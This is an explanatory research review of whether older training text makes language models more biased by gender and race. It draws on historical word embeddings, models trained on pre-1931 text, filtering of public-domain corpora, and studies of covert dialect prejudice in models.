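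Among the five decades for which the researchers list figures, the patterns for White and Black people were least alike around 1900. The correlation between them was 0.42, compared with 0.60 in the oldest text, from around 1800, and 0.73 in the 1990s. If a model copied these differences, training it on books from around 1900 would produce a sharper racial contrast than training it on books from a century earlier.

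While the tone in books stayed stable, people reported fewer negative stereotypes in surveys. In 1933, 75 percent of the Princeton students surveyed chose "lazy" as a trait of Black Americans, compared with 11 percent between 2000 and 2007. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that people avoid admitting to negative stereotypes in surveys, but that the association can persist in their writing. The books are therefore more useful than the surveys for predicting a model's behaviour.

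The measure of tone relies on ratings from modern readers, who may judge some words differently from readers in 1800. The word "black" also names a colour, and its embedding combines both meanings. A book's publication date can also differ from the age of the views it contains, because publishers reprint old works and a historian writing in 1980 may describe the attitudes of 1800.

### Associations that changed direction

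A stereotype can also switch from one group to the other. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar–Postwar Transition* (Sakai, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) reports that this happened to "journalist" in the books analysed in *The Geometry of Culture* (Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans). The word was associated more with men until the early 1950s and more with women afterwards. Over the century, "nurse" became less strongly associated with women and "engineer" less strongly with men, but neither association reversed. A model trained on text from 1930 should therefore exaggerate today's stereotypes for nurses and engineers but reverse the one for journalists.

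Embeddings offer only weak evidence of another reversal for clerical work, which passed from men to women. In the 2017 version of Garg and colleagues' study, "clerical" first appears among the ten most female occupations in the 1930s, and it returns in the 1940s and 1970s. But the lists for various decades also include mechanics, janitors and sailors. Sailors may appear because English writers traditionally call ships "she". Entering the top ten is also weaker evidence of a reversal than moving from the male side to the female side.

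Predicting a model's associations from employment statistics alone can go badly wrong, as it does for "secretary". Women hold most secretarial jobs, yet in the news embeddings "secretary" headed the list of occupations that looked more male than their workforce share would predict. A likely reason is that newspapers often use the word for senior politicians, such as the American secretary of state.

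Colonial newspapers show a clearer reversal. *Measuring Intersectional Biases in Historical Documents* (Borenstein, Stańczak and colleagues, 2023) uses 5.9 million sentences from English-language Caribbean newspapers, mostly from between 1770 and the 1870s. It applies the Word Embedding Association Test to embeddings of this text and of modern news. Women were closer than men to words for manual labour in the colonial papers, while men were closer in modern news. The researchers suggest that people of the time seldom recognised women's intellectual and administrative work.

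The usual gender stereotypes appeared only for White people. The newspapers associated White women with "pretty" and "beautiful", White men with "brave" and "ingenious", and non-White men with "active" and "tall". Borenstein and colleagues connect some of the language about non-White women to advertisements offering them for sale or hire, in which agreeableness was a selling point. A single gender score for this corpus would mostly describe White people, because only 8,525 of the roughly 600,000 people the software identified counted as non-White.

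Scanning errors garbled many words in these papers, and the software treated everyone as White unless a keyword indicated otherwise. When one of the researchers checked 56 cases by hand, about 80 percent had the right gender and race, and many of the supposed women in the wider data were ships. Even allowing for such errors, men outnumbered women by almost five to one. A model trained on these papers would probably learn to predict "he" in most sentences about a person, whatever the person's job.

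In the Caribbean papers, the association between gender and the roles of family and career grew stronger between the late eighteenth century and the 1870s. Sakai and colleagues also found no steady decline in Japanese books and magazines, using separate embeddings for each year from 1900 to 1998. Words for work and politics moved further towards men until the end of the Second World War, then back towards women after the American-led occupation introduced equal rights. Words for the home stayed close to women throughout.

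In Japanese text, the score for work fell by 0.00017 a year before 1945 and rose by 0.00016 a year afterwards. Leaving aside any sudden jump in 1945, text from the 1990s therefore linked work with men about as strongly as text from 1900. A model trained on text from around 1940 would probably make that link more strongly than one trained on text from 1900. The date of the text would therefore be a poor guide to the strength of the bias unless one also knew the history of the period.

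### How much of it reaches a model

Over 95 percent of OLMo 2's pretraining text came from the web, so digitised old books must make up less than 5 percent of it. Some web pages reproduce out-of-copyright novels or quote old documents, but most web text dates from the 1990s or later, because the public web did not exist before then.

A small share of old text has little effect on common words. Suppose that a fraction f of a word's uses come from old text, where a share m(old) of the people it describes are men, and the rest come from recent text, where the share is m(new). The corpus as a whole then has

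m = f × m(old) + (1 − f) × m(new).

Suppose 2 percent of the sentences about clerks are old, and 95 percent of those are about men, compared with 30 percent of the recent ones. The share about men is then 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.30, or about 31 percent, which is one percentage point higher than in the recent text alone. For a rare word such as "apothecary", old text might supply 60 percent of the uses. If 98 percent of the people in those uses were men, compared with half in recent text, the overall share of men would be 79 percent.

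A language model also uses the surrounding words, so it need not average older and modern text. It can predict that a clerk is a man in Victorian prose, where clerks were usually men, and a woman in a modern email. Old text could therefore noticeably affect a model's output when the prompt resembles it, even if it hardly affects the results of a standard test in modern English.

Copyright could lead developers to use far more old text. The legal scholar Amanda Levendowski argued in 2018 that it pushes them towards old public-domain works, which anyone may copy. In the Japanese data, the amount of text researchers could collect falls sharply from about 1970 onwards, because copyright limited which works the national library could digitise.

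This argument mostly does not fit large developers. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, observe that makers of closed models regularly train on copyrighted material, and mention a lawsuit against OpenAI over newspaper articles. The argument works much better for developers who avoid such material. Common Corpus, which Arnett and colleagues describe as the largest public-domain dataset for training language models, consists mainly of books and periodicals in several languages. Most of its texts come from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and some are much older. A developer who switched from web pages to this collection would be legally safer but would replace recent text with text from the period of slavery and colonial rule.

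### Filtering historical text

Developers usually remove some offensive text before pretraining, but the standard tools work poorly on old documents. Arnett and colleagues tried a classifier designed for modern web text on a sample of Common Corpus. It gave higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters or with harmless words such as "army" and "fear". Lists of banned words also flag harmless text. In one set of historical newspapers, a word that such lists treat as an insult always referred to a female dog or another animal. Public-domain text is scarce, so harmless documents removed by mistake are hard to replace.

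The researchers instead built a classifier from historical examples. They first wrote instructions for scoring a passage from 0 to 3 on four kinds of bias (race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability) and on violence. A score of 1 means that the passage implies a biased belief, 2 that it states one clearly, and 3 that it promotes hatred or the superiority of one group. Human annotators scored a few passages, and Meta's Llama 3.1 came closest to their scores among the three models tested. The researchers then used Llama to label two million samples in nine languages, which they released as ToxicCommons. They trained their classifier, Celadon, on about 640,000 of them.

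For each kind of bias, Llama generally gave a score above 0 to fewer than 5 percent of the texts. Violence was more common, partly because all the models were highly sensitive to any description of it. These rates are surprisingly low for writing of this age, and human annotators scored only 15 passages to check them. The instructions also reserved a score of 3 for the most offensive passages.

A text can score low and still contain stereotypes. A novel in which every doctor is a man and every nurse is a woman would probably score 0 for gender bias because it doesn't promote hostile beliefs, but a model trained on it would still learn to predict "he" after "doctor". Filtering of this kind should therefore reduce openly racist or sexist output more than stereotyped associations.

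Arnett and colleagues propose keeping mildly biased texts with a content warning and rewriting the worst ones. Rewriting preserves scarce material but makes its age harder to define. If a present-day model rewrites a pamphlet from 1850, the result combines a nineteenth-century subject with twenty-first-century language and values. A developer might accept this mixture, but it would spoil an experiment on how the age of text affects bias.

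### Why a few recent years are a weak test

Zhou, Bollegala and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *Evaluating Short-Term Temporal Fluctuations of Social Biases in Social Media Data*, tested whether bias changes as a model learns from newer text. They compared versions, dated March 2020 to September 2022, of a RoBERTa model that was trained further every three months on new posts from X, formerly Twitter. The table gives the average score for each test and how much the score typically varied between versions (the standard deviation).

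| Test | Average score | Typical variation |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, all items | 57.2 | 1.1 |
| StereoSet, gender | 58.0 | 2.5 |
| StereoSet, race | 56.3 | 1.0 |
| CrowS-Pairs, all items | 45.9 | 1.4 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 48.6 | 2.2 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race and colour | 38.5 | 5.8 |

The overall scores were stable, but some categories varied more. On StereoSet, the religion score rose from 51 to 63 over the period. Race was the steadiest category on StereoSet and the least steady on CrowS-Pairs, so how much racial bias appears to fluctuate depends on the test. Random variation could also explain part of the fluctuation, since Pythia models that differed only in random seed varied by nearly 7 points on the race items of CrowS-Pairs.

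We can infer little from this stability about the effect of much older text, because stereotypes in writing usually change too slowly for a difference to show within two and a half years. In the books that Charlesworth and colleagues studied, trait patterns ten years apart had an average correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.76 for patterns fifty years apart and 0.52 for patterns almost two centuries apart. In Garg and colleagues' study, competence words took decades to become noticeably more associated with women.

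Each model also built on the one before, starting from RoBERTa, and kept much of what RoBERTa had learned from its original corpus. New posts could only adjust existing associations, so even a large change in the posts might have had a small effect on the scores. Measuring the effect of a century's difference in text requires models trained from scratch on old text alone.

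## What models trained only on older text show

Researchers can come closest to an experiment on the age of text by training similar models on writing from different periods and giving them the same prompts. When some researchers did this with popular novels, the models trained on older novels described chief executives as men more often. Others have trained models from scratch on text published before 1931, but they have mostly tested the models' knowledge, so there is much less evidence about bias.

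### Novels from seven decades

Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, sorted 593 popular novels by decade, from the 1950s to the 2010s. They then fine-tuned three existing assistants (Llama 3 70B, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Mixtral 8x7B) on each decade's novels. Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a much smaller set of text. This produced seven versions of each assistant, one per decade.

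Each version completed unfinished sentences about a person in some role, such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is". The researchers collected 50 completions per sentence and had GPT-4 sort them by gender, mostly from pronouns. A completion with no clear sign of gender, such as a name alone, counted for neither men nor women.

In the Llama version trained on novels from the 1950s, 60 percent of the chief executives were men and 8 percent were women. In the version trained on novels from the 2010s, 42 percent were men and 22 percent were women. The share of men fell by a similar amount in the other two models, but the share of women hardly changed in Gemini (from 20 to 22 percent). The table averages the three models.

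| Role | Men, 1950s novels | Men, 2010s novels | Women, 1950s novels | Women, 2010s novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 63% | 43% | 14% | 25% |
| Top physics student | 51% | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Murderer | 78% | 72% | 3% | 7% |
| Homemaker | 9% | 6% | 39% | 21% |
| Nurse | 1% | 4% | 77% | 75% |

Fifty completions is a small sample, and chance could just about explain Llama's rise from 4 female chief executives to 11. The fall in male chief executives is more convincing because it occurred in all three models.

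Only some stereotypes weakened. The versions trained on old and new novels made nurses women about equally often. The versions trained on recent novels described homemakers as women much less often, but they gave more completions with no clear gender rather than more men. Among homemakers whose gender was clear, 81 percent were women in the 1950s versions and 78 percent in the 2010s versions. Older fiction therefore seems to make a model's chief executives more male without making its nurses more female, though five sentences are too few to show how far that pattern extends.

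The result for chief executives cannot come directly from descriptions of CEOs in the older novels. When Madhusudan and colleagues tried to compute word embeddings from the same books, they found that the term does not appear in the 1950s set. The models had learned it in their original training on modern text. The novels must have changed the answers indirectly, perhaps through portrayals of bosses and company presidents, or because most of the characters are men.

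Race changed less, and less consistently. The researchers highlight that the share of Black mathematicians in Llama's completions fell from 28 to 6 percent. But the share rose from 20 to 34 percent in Gemini's completions and fell only from 14 to 10 percent in Mixtral's. The 1950s versions also made surgeons Black as often as White, averaging 20 percent each, which is hard to attribute to bestsellers of that decade. One possible explanation is that the models had to fill in the surgeon's race, and people may mention race mainly when they consider it unusual for the job. The models may also have kept associations from their modern training.

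Madhusudan and colleagues argue that the biases came mainly from the books, because the three models gave similar answers after fine-tuning. That agreement is weak evidence, since all three had also learned from modern text, which links nurses with women too. Differences between decades are better evidence, because every version of a model was identical before fine-tuning. These differences probably understate the effect of older text, since fine-tuning on fewer than a hundred novels adjusts a model's associations without replacing them. The novels also cover only 70 years, so even the oldest set is much more recent than the Victorian text in the usual forecast.

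### Why researchers train from scratch

When a modern model imitates old writing, the result can still have modern features. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that including examples of period prose in a prompt did not make a modern model write consistently in period style. Fine-tuning produced text that fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still tell it from authentic historical writing. The paper tentatively concludes that reliable simulation of historical perspectives may require pretraining on period text.

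Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, measured the same problem through Polish spelling. Before 1918, Polish printers used both the older "komisya" (commission) and the now standard "komisja", and other words varied in the same way. Kocur placed four old newspaper passages with the older spelling before a prompt and counted the spellings in the continuations. A model trained only on text from 1800 to 1918 used the modern spelling in 3 percent of cases, while two modern Polish base models used it in 45 and 77 percent. If modern models only partly adopt a spelling that appears throughout the passages in their prompt, instructions are unlikely to remove their assumptions about men and women.

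The table compares four historical models, meaning models trained from scratch on text published before a stated year.

| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens of English, mostly books |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 1918 | 349 million in the largest version | 6.7 billion tokens of Polish, mostly periodicals |
| talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of English, including books, newspapers, patents and case law |
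| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946, depending on the version | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |

A model's cutoff year is an upper limit, and most of its training text can be much older. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus that begins in 1700 and comes mainly from the nineteenth century, so TypewriterLM is closer to a nineteenth-century model than its cutoff suggests. Digital Humanities Now's *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) makes the same point about talkie-1930. This affects forecasts for occupations that passed from men to women. A model with a 1930 cutoff could still associate clerks with men because much of its text dates from before clerical work passed to women.

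StoriesLM, a family of smaller models, could show such changes more precisely. They are BERT models trained on American newspapers, with cutoffs between 1900 and 1963. Researchers could remove a pronoun from a sentence and compare how the models fill the gap. But the later models were also trained on the earlier years' text, so the comparison would probably understate how quickly newspapers changed.

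### Ethnic prejudice in a Polish model

Present-day bias test sets such as CrowS-Pairs could miss the prejudices of a model that writes only old Polish, so Kocur tested the largest Wieszcz-XIX model with openings taken from period documents. These openings named no national, ethnic or religious group, and Kocur examined what the model added.

Of 2,577 continuations, 320 (12.4 percent) mentioned a group. Kocur read a random sample of 32 of these and judged three to be prejudiced. If the 32 were typical, about 1.2 percent of all the continuations contained prejudice against a group that the opening had not mentioned. Because the sample is so small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 3 percent.

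Using AI models as judges did not solve the problem. When five modern models applied the same written criterion to 301 flagged continuations, the strictest classed 39.9 percent as prejudiced and the most lenient 6.3 percent. Two studies of the same historical model could therefore report rates that differ by a factor of about six because they used different judges.

The models readily produced prejudiced text when the prompt raised the subject. Kocur prompted two of them with the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia". The 107-million-parameter version produced a stock antisemitic figure of the time, the Jewish tavern-keeper who encourages drunkenness. The largest version imitated a demographic report, with population figures that contradicted one another. These are single samples, but they show that the models learned hostile ways of writing about Jews from the period's press.

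The screen suggests that a historical model can contain a good deal of prejudice that seldom appears under neutral prompts, so the measured rate of prejudice depends heavily on what the prompts are about. It does not show that older text makes a model more prejudiced than modern text would, because Kocur reports no results for modern models on the same openings. The screen also did not test for gender bias.

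### A hiring answer from 1913

In a sample answer published on the Ranke-4B project's GitHub page, the 1913 version of the model chose a male candidate over an equally qualified woman. This matches the forecast about older text, whereas recent base models slightly favor women.

The answer is a single sample, and developers usually pick samples to show what a model can do. It would need the same checks as any other hiring result, including tests across many occupations and with the candidates in both orders.

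Post-training may also have made the preference in the answer stronger or weaker than it is in the base model. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth state in *History LLMs* that they both pretrained and fine-tuned Ranke-4B only on text from before each cutoff. If so, modern ideas about hiring did not shape the answer. A question about men and women in general may also elicit the period's opinions on women's employment more directly than a pair of applications would.

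### talkie-1930 and its twin

talkie-1930 is the most promising subject for a controlled test. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, a collection of recent web text. The twin has the same architecture and used the same amount of computation. A difference in bias between the two base models could not come from the design or size of the network, or from post-training.

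The two models are also similar enough in ability for a meaningful comparison. talkie-1930 performs about as well as its twin on basic language understanding and arithmetic. It performs worse on tests of knowledge, but its overall shortfall shrinks by about half when Levine and colleagues remove questions nobody could have answered in 1930.

Modern test wording is less of a problem for talkie-1930 than for some other historical models. Luo and colleagues took everyday scenes from HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation, and had a modern AI model rewrite them in the prose of around 1800. With the rewritten scenes, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36 to 40 percent, while that of the modern base model Qwen3-4B fell from 66 to 54 percent. talkie-1930 scored 51 percent on the modern version and 52 percent on the old one. A bias test in modern English could therefore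 underestimate TypewriterLM's stereotypes, but is less likely to underestimate talkie-1930's.

The simplest test for stereotyped associations would be to compare the probabilities that each model gives "he" and "she" after the same sentences about jobs. Researchers would again need to separate the effect of each occupation from the model's general lean toward "he" or "she", by subtracting the model's average log odds of "she" from its log odds for that occupation.

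Suppose the models gave "she" the following probabilities, with "he" receiving the rest. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Occupation | "She", talkie-1930 | "She", web twin | Effect, talkie-1930 | Effect, web twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 90% | 85% | +3.7 | +1.6 |
| Engineer | 2% | 15% | −2.3 | −1.9 |
| Clerk | 5% | 60% | −1.4 | +0.3 |

The average log odds would be −1.5 for talkie-1930 and +0.1 for the twin, so the historical model would lean much more towards men overall. It would also have stronger stereotypes about nurses and engineers, but its stereotype about clerks would be the opposite of the twin's. A single bias score could hide this reversal. Evidence from older books suggests this kind of result, with jobs in general more closely associated with men and the stereotypes about a few occupations reversed.

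Testing which job candidates talkie-1930 prefers could also help explain why recent base models slightly favour women. A model whose corpus ended just before 2022 could rule out only chatbot text as the cause. talkie-1930's text also predates company diversity statements, so if its base model favoured women, neither chatbot text nor those statements could be necessary for the preference, provided that little modern text had entered the corpus. The applications would need jobs and qualifications that existed in 1930, because a model cannot sensibly assess software engineers if its training text never mentions them.

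Levine and colleagues report no bias test of either model, though they warn that talkie-1930 reflects the culture and values of its texts and may produce offensive output. Other researchers can compare the two models for bias, since a converted copy of the web model is available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They will need to check which model they have downloaded, because the description there gives the web model's training data as pre-1931 text. That contradicts the developers' account and was apparently copied from the page for the historical model.

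Studies that compare talkie-1930 with an ordinary modern assistant are much less controlled. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, had 240 people interact with either talkie-1930 or GPT-5.5 and predict how that model would judge morally contested situations. Those who used talkie-1930 became less inclined to believe that people in the past were more moral. The experiment measured the participants' beliefs, not the models' biases, and the two models differ in much more than the age of their text. The researchers acknowledge that no available model differs from a historical one only in its training cutoff.

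Even the web twin does not meet that standard, because talkie-1930 learned from books, newspapers, patents and court cases, while its twin learned from web pages. Modern court cases may mention men more often than modern web pages do, so some of the difference between the models could come from the kind of text rather than its age. A third model trained on modern books, newspapers, patents and court cases would help separate the two effects.

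There is only one model of each kind, so a difference of a few points between talkie-1930 and its twin could come from the random seed, as it did among the Pythia models. The seed would be less likely to explain a reversal for several occupations or a large difference in the overall probability of "she".

### Leakage

A historical model is useful for this purpose only if its text comes from before the cutoff. Leakage occurs when later text or values reach the model, usually because a library recorded the wrong date or because an old book has a modern introduction or footnotes. An earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters could identify Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name New Deal laws. The larger version can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany.

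Luo and colleagues measured leakage by asking historical models about events before and after their cutoffs. The conversational version of talkie-1930 gave correct information about 53 percent of the earlier events and 0.9 percent of the later ones. TypewriterLM has two conversational versions, and the one that more often also got the year right gave correct information about 20 percent of earlier events and 0.6 percent of later ones. Leakage of facts is therefore uncommon in both models. The base models' figures are weaker evidence that leakage is rare. For example, talkie-1930's base version gave correct information about only 0.3 percent of later events, but also only 9 percent of earlier ones, so its answers may have left out much of what the model had learned.

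Some leaks directly concern race. Luo and colleagues traced one of TypewriterLM's leaked answers, about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a series that began publication before 1913. The library's records gave every volume the date of the first, so later volumes passed the filter.

Kocur searched the Polish corpus for words and phrases that could only come from after 1918. "Hitler" appeared in 331 documents before filtering and in none afterwards. Such searches miss later text that contains none of these terms. At least 90 later documents remained, including volumes of Proust in a Polish translation from the late 1930s. Kocur estimates that known later text from one of the two sources makes up between 0.04 and 0.38 percent of the corpus.

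The model's output shows little sign of information from the later period. When Kocur prompted it with the opening of a sentence about the fall of the Berlin Wall, it gave the year as 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince.

Such a small amount of leakage should hardly change the associations of common words, just as a small amount of old text hardly changes those in a modern corpus. The effect could be much larger for subjects that rarely appear in old text. If a corpus contains almost nothing from before 1913 about equal treatment in hiring, a few misdated journals could supply most of what the model learns about it.

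Leaked values are harder to find than leaked facts. Researchers can check whether a model knows about the Civil Rights Act, but a mild answer about women's work could come from a modern introduction or from a progressive writer of 1910. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not capture later social values. Any that leaked in would usually make the historical model more like its modern counterpart, so comparing the two would understate the effect of old text.

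### Scanning errors

Software transcribed all of talkie-1930's training text from printed pages. In the developers' experiments, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 percent. Modern transcription software is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into old documents.

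Scrambled pages may affect bias more than misspelled words do. Kocur examined 20 short passages from the Polish corpus by hand. Eleven were readable, with errors in 0.68 percent of characters, but the other nine were beyond correction. In some of the nine, the software had mixed lines from neighbouring columns, so a sentence about a nurse could continue with words from an article about a general.

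Errors like these probably weaken a model's associations between jobs and pronouns. They would not remove a general surplus of "he", since that depends less on which words appear next to each other. A historical model could therefore lean strongly towards men but show weaker occupational stereotypes than the original pages contained. To test this, researchers could add the same kinds of errors to modern web text and train another twin on it.

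### Modern judges and an uneven record

Training a historical base model to hold conversations can introduce modern values. Levine and colleagues first trained talkie-1930 on question-and-answer pairs drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers, and finally trained it on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this shapes the model's behaviour in anachronistic ways. If the conversational version of talkie-1930 favoured women, the preference might come from Claude rather than the books.

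Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this by limiting TypewriterLM's example answers to words from a historical source passage and a short list of common function words. Claude Opus still wrote the first thousand instructions, and an AI model filtered the larger set that followed. Restricting vocabulary also doesn't guarantee old values, because someone could argue for equal pay using only words in print in 1913. Tests on the base models avoid the problem altogether.

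The remaining limitation is that historical models learn from what people printed and libraries kept. Almost 98 percent of TypewriterLM's text comes from books in Harvard Library's collections, and nearly four fifths of the Polish text comes from a single digital library in Kraków. The popular novels that Madhusudan and colleagues studied were written mostly by White authors, and by more men than women. Göttlich and colleagues cite Ahmad's warning that unequal survival and digitisation of documents can lead historical models to reproduce colonial hierarchies.

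This limitation is less serious for forecasting a model's bias than for studying the past, because a forecast concerns the model's training text, whoever wrote it. But if TypewriterLM associated servants with Black women, for example, that would be evidence about the books in Harvard's library, not about how Black women in 1913 described themselves. Two historical models with the same cutoff could also differ because one was trained on novels and the other on newspapers, so a forecast needs to specify the kind of text as well as its date.

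## Whether racial stereotypes in models date from an earlier era

Researchers can study how older attitudes affect language models by training a model on old text, or by comparing the stereotypes of ordinary models with those of different decades. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) took the second approach in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, using surveys of students' stereotypes about Black Americans that go back to the 1930s. The traits that models linked with a Black dialect most resembled those in the oldest survey. Prejudice in recent writing is a better explanation for this than the models having absorbed the attitudes of the 1930s.

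### The Princeton surveys

In 1933 the psychologists Katz and Braly published a survey of 100 Princeton students, who chose from a list of 84 adjectives the five that seemed most typical of each of ten ethnic and national groups. Other researchers repeated the survey at Princeton in 1950 and 1967 and published their results in 1951 and 1969. Psychologists call the three studies the Princeton Trilogy. In *Stereotyping by Omission*, Bergsieker, Leslie and colleagues added a fourth round with students surveyed in 2000 and 2007, and described how acceptable open prejudice was in each period.

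| Published | Students | Social pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1933 | 100 | Many people feared losing status if they spoke well of stigmatised groups |
| 1951 | 333 | Mixed, with tolerance expected in some settings and intolerance in others |
| 1969 | 150 | Growing pressure to speak tolerantly |
| 2012 | 135 | Strong disapproval of ethnic prejudice |

The students' descriptions of non-European groups, including African Americans, became much more favourable. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average rose by 0.84, while the average for European groups hardly changed. The first three samples were all male and mostly White, but White men in the latest sample gave much the same answers as everyone else, so a change in who took the survey does not explain the trend.

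The improvement came mostly from what students left out. In later surveys, students stopped mentioning the intelligence of a group once described as ignorant, and chose traits such as "passionate" instead of calling it "intelligent". Fiske, Bergsieker and colleagues argue in *Images of black americans* that calling Black Americans gregarious and passionate suggests warmth, but that ignoring their competence implies that they lack it.

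Bergsieker and colleagues also found this habit when they asked participants to describe an imaginary student called Pat, who was either intelligent but unkind or kind but unintelligent. Participants left out Pat's bad quality more often when the audience for their description was more public, mainly because they worried about how they themselves would appear. Some of the change since 1933 may therefore be in what people will admit to.

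The original instructions also left it unclear whether students should report their own beliefs or stereotypes they knew others held. *Changes and Stagnation in Contemporary Racial Stereotypes* (Ash, Scott and colleagues, 2024) measured the two separately and found that the content of stereotypes about Black people had shifted overall.

### The same message in two dialects

African American English (AAE) is a dialect that developed among the descendants of enslaved people in the United States. Its features include "be" for habitual actions, "finna" for the immediate future, and leaving out "is" or "are". Many but not all Black Americans speak it.

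Hofmann and colleagues adapted a method from the study of language attitudes, in which listeners hear the same message in two dialects and judge the speakers. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English (AAE) and translations of those tweets into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation has "I am" in place of "I be". They put each version into prompts that did not mention race, such as "a person who says ... tends to be", and measured the probability the models gave to each adjective from the Princeton list as the next word.

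For an adjective x and n pairs of tweets, the association score is

q(x) = (1/n) × the sum over pairs of ln [P(x | AAE tweet) / P(x | standard tweet)].

A positive score means the model links the adjective more with the AAE speaker. If "lazy" were 20 percent more likely after every AAE tweet, its score would be ln 1.2, or about 0.18. The researchers also compared 2,000 AAE tweets with 2,000 unrelated standard ones, since speakers of different dialects often write about different subjects. The two comparisons gave similar results overall.

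The main tests covered 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 had no training on human feedback, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did. A further test compared GPT-3.5 with the base model GPT-3.

### Traits, jobs and verdicts

The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly with AAE included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". All three were also among the top five for African Americans in the 1933 and 1951 surveys. To compare the models with each survey, Hofmann and colleagues used a version of average precision, which is high when the survey's top adjectives come near the top of the model's ranking. For example, if a survey has three top adjectives, the model might rank them first, second and fifth. The share of the model's words that are on the survey's list is then 1/1 down to the first position, 2/2 down to the second and 3/5 down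 to the fifth, and the average precision is the mean of these shares, 0.87. The researchers averaged this score over the survey's top one, top two and so on up to its top five, which gives more weight to the students' most common choices.

The adjectives that the models linked with AAE agreed most with those in the 1933 survey. Agreement fell with each later survey, almost to the level of chance for the one published in 2012. The adjectives most linked with AAE were also less favourable than those in any of the surveys.

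Hofmann and colleagues then replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The jobs least associated with AAE, such as professor, psychologist and economist, mostly required a degree. The jobs most associated with it included cook, soldier and guard, and several in music and entertainment. A job's association with AAE explained about 19 percent of the variation in its prestige.

The models judged imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant that had nothing to do with any crime. They convicted speakers of African American English (AAE) in 68.7 percent of cases and speakers of standard English in 62.1 percent. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they sentenced AAE speakers to death rather than life imprisonment in 27.7 percent of cases, and speakers of standard English in 22.8 percent. Dialect alone can therefore change a model's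 decision, though these trials did not test how a model would judge a full case file.

Each of the eight AAE features tested produced the stereotype on its own, and texts with more of these features produced a stronger one. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text indicated that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against errors could adequately explain the results.

### Open and hidden bias

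Open bias is what a model associates with people when the prompt states their race, and hidden bias is what it associates with them when the prompt only suggests their race, for example through dialect. When Hofmann and colleagues used the words "Black" and "White" instead of tweets, the adjectives the models associated with Black people were much more favourable, and in RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 they were more favourable than in any of the student surveys. The open stereotypes were closest to those in the 2012 survey, though the agreement was rarely better than chance.

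Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 gives some idea of what post-training changed. In the table, favourability is the average rating of the top five adjectives, on a scale from −2 to 2. Strength is the average association score of the adjectives in the 1933 stereotype minus that of the other adjectives.

| Measure | GPT-3 (base) | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourability, race stated | +0.22 | +1.05 |
| Favourability, dialect only | −1.15 | −1.03 |
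| Strength, race stated | +0.14 | −0.12 |
| Strength, dialect only | +0.15 | +0.19 |

Open bias fell significantly on both measures, while the small changes in hidden bias could be due to chance. The gap between the two already existed in GPT-3, and post-training widened it. Larger models also showed less open prejudice and more hidden prejudice than smaller ones, although they were better at predicting AAE text.

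Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers know about open racism and remove it, first by filtering the corpus and later through human feedback. Common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally.

### Attitudes from the 1930s or from today

Commenting on the study's results, Jurafsky, one of its authors, refers to "terrible stereotypes from centuries ago" in Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI*. Gupta, in *AI generates harsher punishments for people who use Black dialect*, describes a hidden racism that "mirrors racism in current society". Both descriptions could be accurate, since an old stereotype can survive in new writing. But they lead to different predictions about the effect of removing old documents from the corpus. Doing so should reduce the bias if it came from those documents, but would make little difference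 if it came from recent web pages.

The models' training text makes the second explanation more likely. The models learned mainly from web text, little of which dates from the 1930s. The tweets also contain spellings such as "finna" and "cus" that rarely appear in print from that time, so a model would have had to learn most of what it associates with them from recent text. Old novels contain dialogue with "ain't" or a missing "is", and a model could apply what it learned there to tweets, but it would have seen many recent examples too.

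The match with the 1933 survey is also weaker evidence than it appears that the models' stereotypes date from that era. The 1933 students gave the least favourable descriptions, so any model that links AAE with unpleasant words will tend to match theirs most closely, wherever it learned the link. The models also reproduced only part of the older stereotype. Students in the surveys chose some positive traits, such as "musical", "religious" and "loyal", while the models' lists had additional negative ones, such as "dirty", "rude" and "aggressive".

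Bergsieker and colleagues' findings suggest another reason for the match. If people still hold some of the old negative views but no longer admit to them in surveys, a model that learned those views from recent writing would best match a survey from a time when people stated them openly. This is plausible because the traits associated with Black people in books were about as negative in the 1990s as in 1800.

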